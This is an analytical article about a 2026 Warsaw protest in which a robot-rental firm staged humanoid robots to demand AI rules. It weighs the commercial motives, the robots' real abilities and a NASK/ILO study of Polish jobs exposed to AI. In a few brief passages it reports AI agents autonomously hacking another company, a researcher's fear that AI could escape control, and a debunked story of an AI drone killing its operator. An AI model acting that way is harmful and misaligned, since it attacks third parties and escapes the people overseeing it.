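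The EU treaties support this. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market but expressly excludes measures on the rights and interests of employed persons. That exclusion is also a problem for Alessio's citizens' proposal, which named Article 114 as one of its legal bases. Its other basis, Article 153, covers protection for dismissed workers, but member states must agree unanimously on such measures.

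But the answer is a better defence of the AI Act than of the government. The act expressly lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and dismissal and retraining are largely national matters. Poland could extend severance pay to smaller firms, or give people a right to retraining when technology eliminates their jobs. The labour ministry would be responsible for those changes, but the organisers took their demand about employment to a ministry that regulates technology. Gawkowski could have explained this to them. Instead he said that his ministry shared their aims, and he offered a commission and sandboxes, which do very little for someone in the clerk's position.

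There is also a case for leaving labour law as it is. A clerk who loses her job to software has the same bills as one whose employer moves the office abroad, and it would be odd to give her more money because of the cause. The cause matters more for retraining. Clerks whose employer relocates can look for similar work elsewhere, but if software takes over invoicing in general, two months' severance and six months of benefit may run out before clerks have learned a new occupation. Whether the existing rules are adequate therefore depends mostly on how many jobs disappear and how quickly, which the organisers and their critics disagree about.

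## The critics' case: a company's publicity and a manufactured panic

Some critics say the protest was publicity for Delta Robots, a company that rents out robots. Others make the political complaint that organised campaigns are manufacturing an alarm about AI that the public does not feel. Either complaint could be right without the other. Delta Robots might have used a fear that many people sincerely hold to advertise its products, and an activist with nothing to sell might try to frighten people who were not worried.

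### The commercial complaint

Kuliś himself conceded much of the complaint about publicity. According to Notes from Poland, he told Gazeta.pl that the campaign "also has public relations value" for Delta Robots. He added that he and his colleagues had "a whole host of concerns" about what would happen without regulation. By his account, the publicity was a side benefit of a warning he would have wanted to give anyway. Outsiders can't check whether that is true, but they can estimate what the publicity was worth.

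The publicity was probably worth more to Delta Robots than it would have been to most robot companies, because drawing attention at events is a large part of what the firm sells. A humanoid waving a flag would be a poor advertisement for a warehouse robot. But for a client who wants something eye-catching at the entrance to a conference, 30 robots that attract the world's press and bring a minister out of his office are close to an ideal demonstration. Attention from abroad was useful too. According to Opole.pl, the firm already had clients in England and the United States in 2025 and was planning a showroom where anyone could watch the robots at work.

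Hajdari wrote that the scene "blurred the line between protest and product demonstration". The picture above her article happens to illustrate this, as it shows a robot dancing at Agibot's stand at a Berlin electronics fair four days before the protest. Delta Robots' name also appeared with AFP's photographs. One caption, in Nukta's *Robots protest rampant AI in Poland* (2026), described the machine giving an interview as "a humanoid robot of Delta Robots Agibot".

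All this publicity was presumably cheap, since the company's main costs would have been transport, staff time and any bookings it turned down.

Campaigns normally seek publicity, and a company can care about an issue and also profit from the attention. The complaint is serious only if the organisers used the cause as a pretext and had little interest in rules once media coverage ended. The campaign's timing and demands give some indication of whether they did.

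### A campaign that began after the vote

Notes from Poland found that Democratism had apparently launched shortly before the protest. That is weak evidence of a pretext, because new campaigns often open with a stunt. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for example, took its talking robot to Parliament Square on the day the campaign launched. But that campaign was a coalition of existing organisations, so a journalist could look up what its members had done before. Democratism had no such record, and the only organisation known to be behind it was a robot company.

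The protest's timing fits poorly with a serious attempt to change the law, because the AI systems act was already law when the robots arrived. A campaign that mainly wanted more protection for workers in that act would have done better to appear in the spring, when members of parliament could still amend it. Perhaps the organisers did not follow the bill closely, or perhaps it was never their main concern. Their stated aim of starting a debate fits the date better, since a debate can start at any time.

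### What a recruitment firm stands to gain

Kuliś also heads Weegree, a recruitment firm, and rules on automation would affect it differently from a robot dealer. Weegree loses business if machines take over jobs that agencies fill, so a law that made automation slower or more expensive could help it. Public money for retraining might also help, because somebody has to find jobs for the people who retrain. Some rules could benefit agencies unintentionally. For example, if Poland raised severance pay only for companies' own employees, agency workers, whom the 2003 act on redundancies already excludes, would become more attractive to employers.

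Other rules would cost Weegree money. Extending severance to agency workers would raise the price of its services, and stricter control of recruitment software would burden any agency that filters applications with software, a use the AI Act already treats as high-risk. Delta Robots would lose from anything that made clients hesitate to install robots, although a rule about dismissals would hardly affect its event rentals.

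One business supplies workers and the other supplies machines, so they partly insure each other. Nobody can tell whether Kuliś would gain or lose on balance until Democratism says which rules it wants. The vagueness is commercially convenient, because a general call for "rules" brings attention and costs neither firm anything, whereas a levy on robots or severance for agency workers would cost one of them money. A demand for either from Democratism would be good evidence that the campaign was more than advertising.

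### The political complaint

The idea that someone is manufacturing a panic about AI comes mainly from the American right. Eastman (2026) applied it to Warsaw in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on 21 September on Legal Insurrection, a conservative American blog. She grouped the Polish event with a march in San Francisco and a protest at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington, and put the word "protests" in quotation marks for all three.

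Her argument is largely an analogy. She compared the San Francisco marchers' "dire warnings of rogue agents and human extinction" to the predictions in earlier episodes of "mass hysteria", which she blamed on "leftists" and their allies in the media. She also linked to an article on her blog about Donald Trump calling AI panic the next climate change hoax. The analogy is meant to persuade readers who think the earlier alarms were false that this one is too. It will not persuade readers who think climate change is real, and a false alarm about one thing is little evidence about another.

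Eastman's direct evidence that the San Francisco march was manufactured is its "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts", which suggested to her "something other than a grassroots movement". Five days later, Welborn (2026) reposted this passage on HotAir, another conservative site, in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*.

T-shirts and an agreed message show that somebody organised the march, but nearly every march is organised. Her case would be stronger with evidence of a hidden sponsor, paid marchers, or a group that had tested messages on the public, picked the most frightening one and paid people to spread it.

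Eastman took the details of the march from a New York Post report. A few dozen people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic, next to a technology conference that had drawn more than 40,000 people, and then to City Hall to demand that officials declare an emergency. The low turnout fits her view that the public is not very alarmed, but it is harder to reconcile with a well-funded operation, which could have paid for a bigger crowd. She also wrote that the march was on a Friday, but it was almost certainly on a Thursday, as the Post reported that same day.

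The Post also mentioned "creepy incidents involving rogue agents". Campaigners may exaggerate the implications of such incidents, but at least one was real. In July, some of OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Notes from Poland. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, then signed an open letter calling for stronger cybersecurity.

### Organised money

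Part of Eastman's case has better support than the evidence she gave. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that FLI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, had funded 30 projects since the previous year to produce online content on the subject. FLI wrote in its application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. A campaign group may therefore have paid for some of the frightening videos people watch about AI.

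Opponents of AI regulation have money as well. The same article described "deep-pocketed" super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump back them. These groups call people in the AI safety movement "doomers" and accuse them of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. If funding made an opinion artificial, much of the opposition to AI regulation would be artificial too.

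Funding on either side also does not show that the public is unconcerned. Fortune (2026) reported in April that anger over data centres had become strong enough to affect legislation, and that New York State had proposed a three-year halt to new permits for them. Many people who object to a data centre near their homes would do so without any prompting from a video. Campaign money can still increase an existing worry or steer it towards a particular demand, and it is very hard for outsiders to separate the two effects.

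Others shared Eastman's suspicion. Four days after the Warsaw protest, Thorne (2026) had already claimed in *The Birth of a Panic*, on the conservative site PJ Media, that an investigator had caught the launch of an orchestrated panic. The Daily Wire criticised the alarm over Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic because he feared that self-improving AI could escape control and destroy humanity. It allowed that such fears might be genuine. The similarity between these articles adds little support to the critics' case, since outlets with similar politics often pick up the same theme, and such coordination is as ordinary in opinion journalism as it is in protests.

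"Manufactured" describes the Warsaw protest better than the San Francisco march, because a company created the Warsaw campaign. The rest of Eastman's account does not fit Warsaw well. No link has come to light between Democratism and the American left or the AI safety movement, and Kuliś was warning about jobs, while the San Francisco marchers were warning about extinction. "Panic" is also the wrong word for Poland, because Kuliś complained that Poles hardly discussed the subject, and the 61 signatures on Democratism's website suggest that he had so far alarmed few people.

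### Was it astroturfing?

Eastman's contrast with a "grassroots movement" raises the question of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign run by an interested party as spontaneous public support. The term comes from a brand of artificial grass. In a clear case, the sponsor hides its involvement and the supporters are not what they appear to be.

Delta Robots took part openly. Lis (2026), in *Niewiarygodne sceny! Pierwszy w historii bunt robotów. Minister alarmuje*, the Super Express report from the scene, named the company as a joint organiser that same afternoon. Kuliś volunteered that he and his colleagues install robots for a living. Someone running a front group would normally avoid telling a tabloid such things on the first day.

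Democratism describes itself less frankly. Its website calls it "a social movement opening the debate" on AI and work, according to IntelliNews. That description gives readers no reason to suspect that a robot dealer was involved. The term "social movement" usually means many people acting together, but the evidence so far is of a company, a spokesman, a website and a few dozen signatories.

Lis remarked that the robots had appeared in place of a crowd of people with banners. If a company pays 30 actors to hold placards, passers-by may believe that 30 citizens care about the issue, but they could not make that mistake about 30 robots. The petition's total also suggests that the campaign wasn't trying to fake public support, because it would hardly have left the number so low if it were.

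The protest was therefore a corporate campaign that Delta Robots ran fairly openly, not astroturfing in the full sense. The critics are right that the company exaggerated the campaign's following by calling it a "social movement". Democratism could correct this by stating on its website who founded and paid for it.

### Fake students and a robot influencer

A clearer case of concealment occurred in March 2015 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. A group that appeared to be students protested against the threat of artificial intelligence and gave interviews to the American broadcaster NPR and the BBC. *Yep, that anti-robot protest at SXSW was a marketing stunt* (Siegel, 2015) then relayed a report by the website io9 that the protest was marketing. The article's text is a little more cautious than its headline. Siegel writes that a grassroots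 protest against robots had seemed almost too good to be true, and that maybe it was.

Both protests used a fear of machines to get international coverage. But the 2015 protesters in Austin sounded like worried students, and listeners did not know to allow for a commercial motive. In Warsaw, Kuliś described his business to a reporter at the scene, so readers of that report could judge his warning with that in mind. The Austin organisers also used human protesters to make the concern look spontaneous, which the Warsaw organisers could not do with robots.

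Edward Warchocki, the humanoid that had given a press conference in the Polish parliament, is a closer commercial comparison. He is a Unitree G1 that Radosław Grzelaczyk, co-founder of the Polish company MERA Robotics, brought from China. ThePrint's *Poland’s newest influencer is a robot. He’s chasing boars, speaking in Parliament* (2026) reports that he became famous in April with a video of him chasing wild boars in Warsaw. The video drew more than 12 million views in three days. According to his website, his videos drew a total of 1.5 billion views in 45 days.

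The boar chase looks like a stunt, and it was useful to a business. MERA's team controls the robot manually in public for safety, so a person was probably steering it when it chased the boars. The robot's website offers it for conferences, openings and galas, and promises that "the TikToks will make themselves". Clients can also pay for a place on its social media accounts or hire other robots for logistics, security and retail. MERA also sells Unitree machines in Poland and planned to import around 100 humanoids by the end of July.

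By the spring, Warchocki had shown that a walking robot in an unexpected place could bring a Polish company enormous publicity. His website lists a meeting with the minister of digital affairs. Delta Robots also offers Unitree machines for events, so it had an example to follow and probably a competitor to outdo. This makes a commercial motive for the September protest more plausible, though it can't show how strong that motive was. MERA presented its robot as entertainment, but Delta Robots issued a warning, and the public has to decide how far to trust it.

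### What Kuliś's interest changes

A speaker's financial interest in a claim does not make it false. AI could be about to eliminate a million Polish jobs even if the person saying so rents out robots.

Doctorow (2023), in *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, discussed an attractive story about AI that really was false. A US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, had described a simulation in which an AI drone killed its own operator to resolve a conflict between its orders. The story spread widely before the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted his talk, explained that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was only a thought experiment. Doctorow argued that the story was compelling because it had a business model. He may be right, but the story was false because nobody had run the simulation, not because it had a business model.

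A speaker's stake in a claim should affect how much their word counts as evidence. That depends on how much more likely they are to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of large job losses in Poland, and an expert with nothing to gain predicts them. If the expert would make that prediction 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise the estimate to about 69%.

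Now suppose the speaker gets valuable publicity from the same prediction, and would make it 90% of the time if it was true and 60% of the time if it was false. The estimate should then rise only to about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a warning deserves less weight when the speaker stands to gain from it. The estimate still rises, so it would be a mistake to treat Kuliś's warning as evidence against job losses.

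Coxon's warning deserves less skepticism than Kuliś's, because Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company over his fears, though he could be sincere and still be wrong. The other side's claims also deserve skepticism, because Meta and OpenAI have money at stake when groups they back dismiss people as doomers.

Kuliś's interest matters most for what he says about robots from his own experience, which outsiders can't check. It is irrelevant to his complaint about the AI systems act, because anyone can check that against the act's text. His figures on threatened occupations are as reliable as the study they come from.

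The shift from Gawron's reassurance about jobs to Kuliś's warning also fits the firm's commercial interest, since reassurance helps a company introduce itself to local clients, while alarm helps it attract the international press. Both men, however, presented robots as already capable of useful work. A robot company has a more constant interest in making that claim than any other, and it is also the claim that most needs independent evidence.

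## What the robots showed about robots

Kuliś was right, in a narrow sense, to offer the robots as proof that the technology already exists. Whether that should worry workers depends on how much of the performance the robots did without human help, and the coverage contains very little about that.

There are three basic ways to control a robot. Someone can write a script, a fixed sequence of movements or words that the robot repeats regardless of what happens around it. Someone can steer the robot from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation. Or the robot can act autonomously, which means its software uses cameras and other sensors to select movements towards a goal a person has set. Many robots combine these methods. For example, an operator might push a joystick forward while the robot's software controls where each foot lands, then press a button to start a scripted wave.

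### Who made the robots

The only model that AFP identified, the A3, is made by Agibot, a Shanghai company that was three years old in July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Agibot presented the A3 in April as part of a new generation of robots. Hajdari repeated Opolska360's claim that Delta Robots built the machines, but that can't be right for the A3.

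The description of Delta Robots as a rental company in Notes from Poland (2026) is therefore better supported. The AFP caption about a robot "of Delta Robots Agibot", which also appeared in The Straits Times, probably combines the names of the owner and the manufacturer.

Reporters did not name the makers of the other robots. Some probably came from Unitree, another Chinese manufacturer whose machines Delta Robots offers. Delta Robots may well have programmed the routines for the protest, and Opolska360 may have taken that to mean the firm built the robots. There is no sign that Delta Robots has manufactured a humanoid.

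The correction slightly helps Kuliś's argument. If an events company can order such robots from abroad, so can any other employer.

### The Agibot A3

The A3 is 173 cm tall and weighs 55 kg, according to the user manual that Agibot (2026) published in May. It has 31 powered joints: seven in each arm, six in each leg, three in the waist and two in the neck. It normally walks at less than 1.2 metres per second, a gentle human pace, and can run at up to 5 metres per second. Each arm can carry 5 kg. A full battery lasts about ten hours if the robot stands for half of that time and walks for the other half.

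Most of its sensors are for interacting with an audience. It has two colour cameras, microphones that pick up sound from all around, touch sensors in the shoulders, and two positioning systems. The specification table lists a laser scanner, a depth camera for reading terrain and another for guiding the hands as absent. The robot could in principle judge distance by comparing images from its two colour cameras, but Agibot describes the cameras only as a way of recognising and responding to people.

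The hands are silicone and come with a spare pair of silicone fists, which the owner attaches with a screwdriver. *AGIBOT A3*, a datasheet from the robot marketplace RBTX, calls them "demo hands". Humanoid.Guide, a trade directory, gives the A3 five points for navigation and none for handling objects. Agibot also makes versions with more joints, up to 57, which may have working fingers. AFP did not say which version its reporter spoke to.

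Agibot markets the A3 mainly as a performer, not as a worker. Its shop page describes the robot as "Born for the stage" and offers the standard version with a package of entertainment skills. Agibot warns there that the abilities in its demonstrations "are not enabled by default" and may require further programming. Its separate product page, *A3*, lists uses in dance and martial arts shows, as a brand ambassador or theme park guide, and in research. In the manual, Agibot tells owners to use the robot only on flat, dry, stable ground, to keep a metre away from it and to avoid crowded spaces. Those conditions can usually be met at a show, but often not in a busy warehouse.

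Humanoid.Guide lists the A3 at $45,000, while a reseller's page, RobotsAsia's *Agibot A3 Series*, lists it at about $110,000. In its own shop, Agibot asks customers to contact its sales team. Agibot gives a designed service life of up to three years, so a robot that lasted that long would cost roughly $15,000 to $37,000 a year, before repairs and its minder's wages. Many employers would pay that for a machine that could do a full-time job.

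Renting costs far more per day. In March, BGR's *Agibot Launches Humanoid Robot Rental Program (And The Price Might Surprise You)* (2026) reported that Agibot would rent out robots in 17 markets, starting at €899 a day. An exhibitor might pay that for a trade fair, but staffing a warehouse at that rate would be very expensive.

### Walking, marching and waving

A humanoid needs constant control to stay upright. Agibot warns that the A3 will collapse if someone triggers the emergency stop, because the joints lose power. Software measures the angles of the joints and the tilt of the body, then adjusts the motors many times a second. No person could make those corrections by hand, so the humanoids outside the ministry were almost certainly balancing by themselves, an achievement that would have astonished most engineers a few decades ago.

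Choosing where to walk is a separate ability. An operator could have walked the A3 in a circle using the handheld two-joystick remote control that comes with it, or a programmer could have set the route in advance. A robot that navigates for itself needs a map or some other way of recognising its surroundings, and Agibot's *LinkSoul User Manual* limits the mapping feature to the A3 Ultra and one other model. An ordinary A3 therefore probably needed an operator or a fixed route.

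AFP did not explain who or what was guiding the robots as they marched in circles. The human supervision that Malinowski mentioned could mean steering the robots or just standing nearby in case one fell. TechSpot (2026) reported that video of the event showed people placing the robots by hand, and that the robots moved little afterwards. It would also be normal for people to steer robots in public, as they do with Edward Warchocki.

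The evidence therefore only partly supports Kuliś's remark that the robots could "already move around freely". They needed no rails or cables, but there is no evidence that they chose their own paths. The same is true of the quadrupeds. Four legs make balancing easier, and an operator can steer a robot dog by remote control too.

Agibot sells formation-keeping as a standard feature. The A3 uses ultra-wideband, a short-range radio system, to find its position to within about 10 cm from the travel time of signals. A central program can then direct each robot to its place. According to RBTX, the software runs on an ordinary computer, sets the robots' movements, speech and formations, and can control more than 100 units. Seven months before the protest, Agibot staged an hour-long show in which humanoids performed dance, magic, comedy and music (Agibot, 2026).

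The organisers may not have used any of this. Agibot's system coordinates Agibot's own robots, and a group that included other manufacturers' machines would probably have needed separate controls. TechSpot's description suggests that people put the robots in rows, which would have been the simplest method and would not be evidence that the robots could coordinate.

Waving a flag requires even less. The A3's owner can choose an arm movement from a list in an app, and the robot performs it without needing to detect the flag. Picking a flag up from a table would be much harder, because the robot would have to locate the pole and grip it firmly enough. Nobody reported seeing a robot do that. If the robot had the A3's standard silicone hands, a person most likely put the flag in place.

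### Slogans and an interview

The chants are the easiest part to explain, because playing a recording through loudspeakers doesn't require a robot. The A3 has two small speakers, so an organiser could also have played the recording through the robots themselves.

In the interview, a journalist asked a question and a reply came from the A3. AFP called the robot "AI-powered", which leaves open how the reply was produced, since a robot can answer a question in several ways, some of which involve very little AI.

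Agibot's *Interactive Secondary Development Guide* for the A2, a sister model, describes the usual arrangement. The robot's microphones record the question, software filters out background noise, and a speech recognition program turns the sound into text. The text then goes to a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. The model also receives instructions about the character it should play, and it builds a reply one word or part of a word at a time. A speech synthesis program reads the reply aloud through the speaker. The language model may be far from the robot. In the guide, the A2 exchanges text with a model in the cloud.

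The owner has a great deal of control over what the robot says. On LinkSoul, Agibot's platform for customising its robots, the owner can write the robot's personality, pick its voice and upload a list of questions with answers. In a setting called "Exhibition Mode", the software searches this prepared material first. Agibot recommends the setting for events because it makes answers more stable and consistent. The owner can also create a skill with up to ten trigger phrases, any of which makes the robot perform set movements and speak set lines.

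A developer can bypass Agibot's system. The company's guide explains how to take the cleaned-up sound from the microphones and send any audio to the speaker. In principle, a hidden person could listen to the journalist and type the replies. Nothing suggests that anyone did this in Warsaw, but a listener could not have ruled it out from one answer.

The answer referred to "the robots present here" and to what they were meant to show. A language model cannot work out why it is outside a Polish ministry unless it gets that information from somewhere, so the organisers had probably put the purpose of the event into its instructions or its prepared answers. The journalist's question, which AFP did not print, could also have supplied some of the context.

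LinkSoul keeps a log of each robot's conversations, so if Delta Robots used the platform, it might be able to settle the matter by publishing the exchange and the instructions it had written. A journalist could also have learned more by asking something the organisers were unlikely to have prepared for, such as what the minister was wearing. A fluent, correct answer would have suggested a live model with access to the cameras, while a return to AI rules would have suggested a script.

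Whichever method the organisers used, the reply was not the robot's opinion. If someone had instructed the same machine to play a lobbyist who opposes regulation, it could have told AFP in the same voice that rules would ruin the industry. A person normally keeps their opinions when they change employer. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in any sense, but even those who think they do could not infer one from a single sentence spoken in a role the organisers had chosen.

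### A performance and a working day

Three months before the protest, Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warned about drawing conclusions from this kind of display. It argued that showing a humanoid perform a task still falls well short of proving that the robot can do it reliably and repeatedly in the real world.

People overestimate humanoid robots partly because of their human shape. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher and co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that people see a robot dance and assume it can do whatever a human dancer could. People don't make that assumption about a robot arm performing the same move. He added that many startups "do kind of prey on that" to raise money. Hurst has a commercial interest because his firm competes with those startups, but as a humanoid maker it has little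 to gain from lowering public expectations.

His point applies to the Warsaw protest. A person who can march, wave a flag and talk to a reporter can also open a door, carry a box upstairs and notice that a colleague has fallen over. Employers hire people partly because one person has all these abilities. In a robot, engineers have to build and test each one separately.

Reliability also matters far more at work than in a show. A robot waving a flag could get one wave in a hundred wrong without anyone caring. A hypothetical robot that placed 99% of parcels correctly would make 50 mistakes in a shift of 5,000 parcels, and somebody would have to notice and correct each one. If a person has to stand beside every robot to catch its errors, or steer it from another room, the employer saves little or no labour.

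The protest was better evidence of what the robots could do than a viral video, in that journalists watched it live and the organisers could not edit out a fall or show only the best of twenty attempts. None of the reports mentions a robot breaking down. But the organisers still chose the place, the time and a set of easy tasks. The protest confirmed what Delta Robots' customers already knew, that the machines were dependable enough for a short public event.

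### Humanoids with jobs

According to Opole.pl, the clients of Kuliś's company included the banks PKO and Santander and the Copernicus Science Centre in Warsaw. Kuliś could have used evidence from that work. A robot greeting bank customers for a year would be better evidence about employment than one waving a flag for an hour at a protest.

Elsewhere, some humanoids had already done factory and warehouse work. TechSpot mentioned BMW's plan to use humanoids from the American company Figure, and the plan led to a trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there over 11 months. They ran for over 1,250 hours, loading about 72 parts an hour. In the same month, Agility reported that its Digit robot had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia.

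Humanoids did this work in paid industrial settings, so they are more than entertainers. But both totals come from the manufacturers and cover narrow, repetitive tasks. Neither total shows how many parts or containers a person would have handled in the same time, or how often someone had to step in, which is what an employer would most want to know.

In May 2026, Figure's robots sorted packages on a livestream that lasted several days. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), a monthly review from an engineers' association, reported that many viewers suspected people were secretly controlling the robots. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, addressed the suspicion in an interview with Bloomberg. A continuous broadcast is a much tougher test than a parade because viewers can count the mistakes. But they still can't tell from the broadcast whether people are controlling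 the robots, and the company still picks the task.

Production figures are easier to find than figures for how many humanoids are working. Agibot's output reached 15,000 humanoids in June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government, which was probably counting every one made so far. Not all of them were necessarily working, since Agibot makes some of its humanoids for the stage, and others may be in laboratories, showrooms or warehouses waiting for buyers. Two months before the protest, Yao Maoqing, a senior executive at Agibot, said the industry would move in 2026 from testing the technology to using it commercially on a large scale, but this was a forecast from a company that sells the robots.

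Agibot designed the G2 Max for heavy factory work and gave it wheels. Agibot (2026) describes it as the company's first heavy-payload robot of this kind, intended for moving materials and stacking pallets. Wheels suit a flat factory floor, where legs would add cost and a risk of falling. A robot that takes over a warehouse job may therefore look nothing like the robots that marched in Warsaw.

Companies' plans for the coming years are much bigger than the published results. The British company Humanoid plans to put between 1,000 and 2,000 robots into the factories of Schaeffler, a German supplier of motion technology, by 2032. IEEE RAS reported that the first were due at German sites after the Warsaw protest, between late 2026 and mid-2027, initially to handle boxes and undergo testing. Hyundai also proposed to deploy humanoids, which led its union to warn of a "huge employment shock", according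 to TechSpot. Both plans show that large manufacturers take humanoids seriously, but companies can delay, shrink or cancel them if the trials go badly.

There appears to be no reliable count of humanoids doing regular paid work in 2026, and no independent data on their speed or failure rates. IEEE RAS expects conventional industrial robots and wheeled machines to keep doing most automated work until humanoids become commercially viable. For now, a Polish factory worker has more reason to expect a new robot arm at work than an A3.

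### What the robots could not show

Kuliś was also worried about knowledge work, but the threat there comes from software, which the organisers had no obvious way to display at a protest. The A3's interview came closest. If a language model composed the reply, AFP's reporter was talking to the kind of technology that might one day do part of an office worker's job, and the robot's body was mostly irrelevant. Kuliś could have demonstrated the same thing by having a laptop process real invoices and an accountant check the results, though this would have attracted far fewer photographers.

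The choice of robots could also mislead people about which jobs to worry about. Someone who watched stiff machines shuffle about outside the ministry might reasonably have felt reassured. That reassurance would be justified in the short term for a warehouse worker, but an accountant would have learned almost nothing, because a robot's clumsiness doesn't show how well software can read an invoice.

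## How many Polish jobs are at risk

Kuliś told Super Express that 30% of occupations were at indirect risk and 5% at direct risk, and he put the 5% at almost a million jobs. The newspaper did not name a source, but the percentages are nearly identical to those in a Polish study from June 2025.

*Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* (Troszyński, Berg et al., 2025) estimated that 30.3% of Polish jobs, about 5.08 million, had some exposure to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code. It put 4.9% of jobs, about 817,500, in the most exposed group. NASK, a Polish state research institute, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for employment, produced the study jointly. Kuliś was probably quoting this study to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which had paid for it.

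### Exposure and displacement

The researchers measured exposure, or how far AI could change the tasks in a job. They did not predict displacement, the loss of work to a machine or program, or estimate how many jobs would be lost or when.

In the study, Troszyński and colleagues sorted exposed jobs into four levels and did not use Kuliś's distinction between direct and indirect threats. The 30% covers all four levels and the 5% only the highest, so the 5% is part of the 30%. At the lowest level, which covers about 1.2 million people, AI could help with only some of the tasks.

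He also spoke of 30% of occupations, but the study's figure is a share of jobs. Of the 2,539 occupations in the Polish classification, 631 (about 25%) are exposed, and 27 (about 1%) are at the highest level. The share of jobs is larger because some exposed occupations employ many people.

Others had already described jobs exposed to AI as jobs at risk. Polskie Radio ran the headline *Up to 5 million Polish jobs at risk from generative AI* in 2025, although the article correctly described partial automation. Paweł Gmyrek, an ILO researcher who worked on the study, told eTrade for all, a platform on digital trade, that he saw "job transformation, not a 'job apocalypse.'"

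People can still lose their jobs when an occupation is transformed rather than fully automated. If software halves the time it takes to process an invoice, a company with six clerks may need only three, or it may keep all six if cheaper processing brings in more work. When cash machines spread through American banks in the 1990s, each branch became cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers for other duties. The exposure figure is the same whether the company keeps three clerks or six, so it cannot be used to predict how many jobs will be lost.

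### From tasks to a national figure

The Polish classification of occupations breaks work down into 29,753 tasks. To score them for *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,640 working people in Poland to rate tasks from their own broad fields, drawn from a sample of 2,861, by how far generative AI could automate them. The final scale runs from 0, for a task that generative AI could not automate at all, to 1, for a task it could automate completely.

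Experts then reviewed 608 of the tasks. Workers had given welding a score of 0.43, for example, and the experts cut it to 0.05 because generative AI cannot do physical work. Two AI models reconciled the ratings and adjusted the rest of the sample. A language model then used the corrected sample as a guide to score every task in the classification. On tasks held back for testing, its scores differed from the team's by about 0.05 to 0.07 on average.

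For each occupation, the researchers calculated the mean task score and the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. An occupation reaches the highest level if its mean is at least 0.6 and its mean minus the standard deviation is at least 0.5. The second condition excludes occupations in which AI could do some tasks very well and others hardly at all.

The invoice clerk, whose dismissal served above as a test of Polish labour law, is one of the 27 occupations at the highest level. Her occupation has seven tasks. Issuing invoices scores 0.75 and keeping the register of business partners 0.72. Correcting invoices, archiving copies and compiling sales registers score 0.68 each. Checking correction notes scores 0.65, as does organising her workstation in line with safety rules. The mean is therefore:

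(0.75 + 0.72 + 0.68 + 0.68 + 0.68 + 0.65 + 0.65) ÷ 7 = 0.69

The standard deviation is only about 0.03, and subtracting it leaves roughly 0.65, so she easily meets both conditions. A roofer is at the other extreme, with a mean of about 0.14 across his 15 tasks, and counts as unexposed. His highest-scoring task is analysing working drawings, at 0.35, while laying tiles scores 0.08.

To get a national figure, the team combined these results with Poland's labour force survey, which records how many people work in each group of occupations. The published groups are fairly broad, so the researchers estimated how many people in each one held the more exposed jobs. They then counted every worker in an exposed occupation as one job, so the clerk adds 1 to the total rather than 0.69.

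### How firm the 30% and 5% are

The clerk's score of 0.69 is the mean of the scores for her tasks. It is not the chance that she will lose her job, or the share of her working day that AI could take over. The classification does not record how long each task takes, so the researchers gave all tasks equal weight. This makes little difference for the clerk, because her scores are close together. It matters more for car, taxi and van drivers. Their mean is only 0.28, but their scores vary so much that the ILO's method still counts them as exposed, at the lowest level. They may well spend most of their day driving, which generative AI doesn't do.

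Some individual scores are also hard to believe. For example, arranging a clerk's desk safely scores 65%, but it is not obvious how a chatbot would do that much of the work.

The 5% figure is sensitive to small changes in the scores. General office clerks have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so they only just qualify for the highest level. A mean of 0.59 would have put the whole occupation one level lower. General secretaries, at 0.58, narrowly miss the highest level.

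Other researchers rank occupations differently. The Polish Economic Institute's *Every fifth worker in Poland holds a job most exposed* used an index of AI in general and counted 3.68 million Poles in the 20 most exposed occupational groups, which include lawyers. On the ILO's index, lawyers have a mean score of 0.36, which counts as minimal exposure. Both results could be reasonable, because the indices measure different things.

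The study also leaves out robots. It deliberately covers only generative AI, which is why welders and roofers score so low. The figures Kuliś quoted in front of the 30 robots were about office software. Women hold about 613,000 of the 817,500 most exposed jobs, many of them clerical. Nobody has produced a comparable Polish estimate for humanoid robots, and the few in industrial use so far do narrow, repetitive work.

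### Almost a million?

The study's figure of 817,500 is based on the 16.72 million people aged 15 to 64 who were in work in late 2023 and the first nine months of 2024. A full 5% of them would be 836,000. Roughly 17 million people work in Poland if those over 64 are included, and 5% of that is about 850,000.

A million jobs would be 5% of the total only if 20 million people were in work. *Raport Otwarcia* (Gmyrek, Kamiński and colleagues, 2024), the opening report of the same project, puts Poland's whole population aged 15 to 64 at 22.98 million, including students, early retirees and people too ill to work. Employment could not have grown to 20 million by September 2026. "More than 800,000" would have been accurate and almost as striking. Rounding up to a million is a smaller error than calling the jobs threatened.

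### What has happened to employment so far

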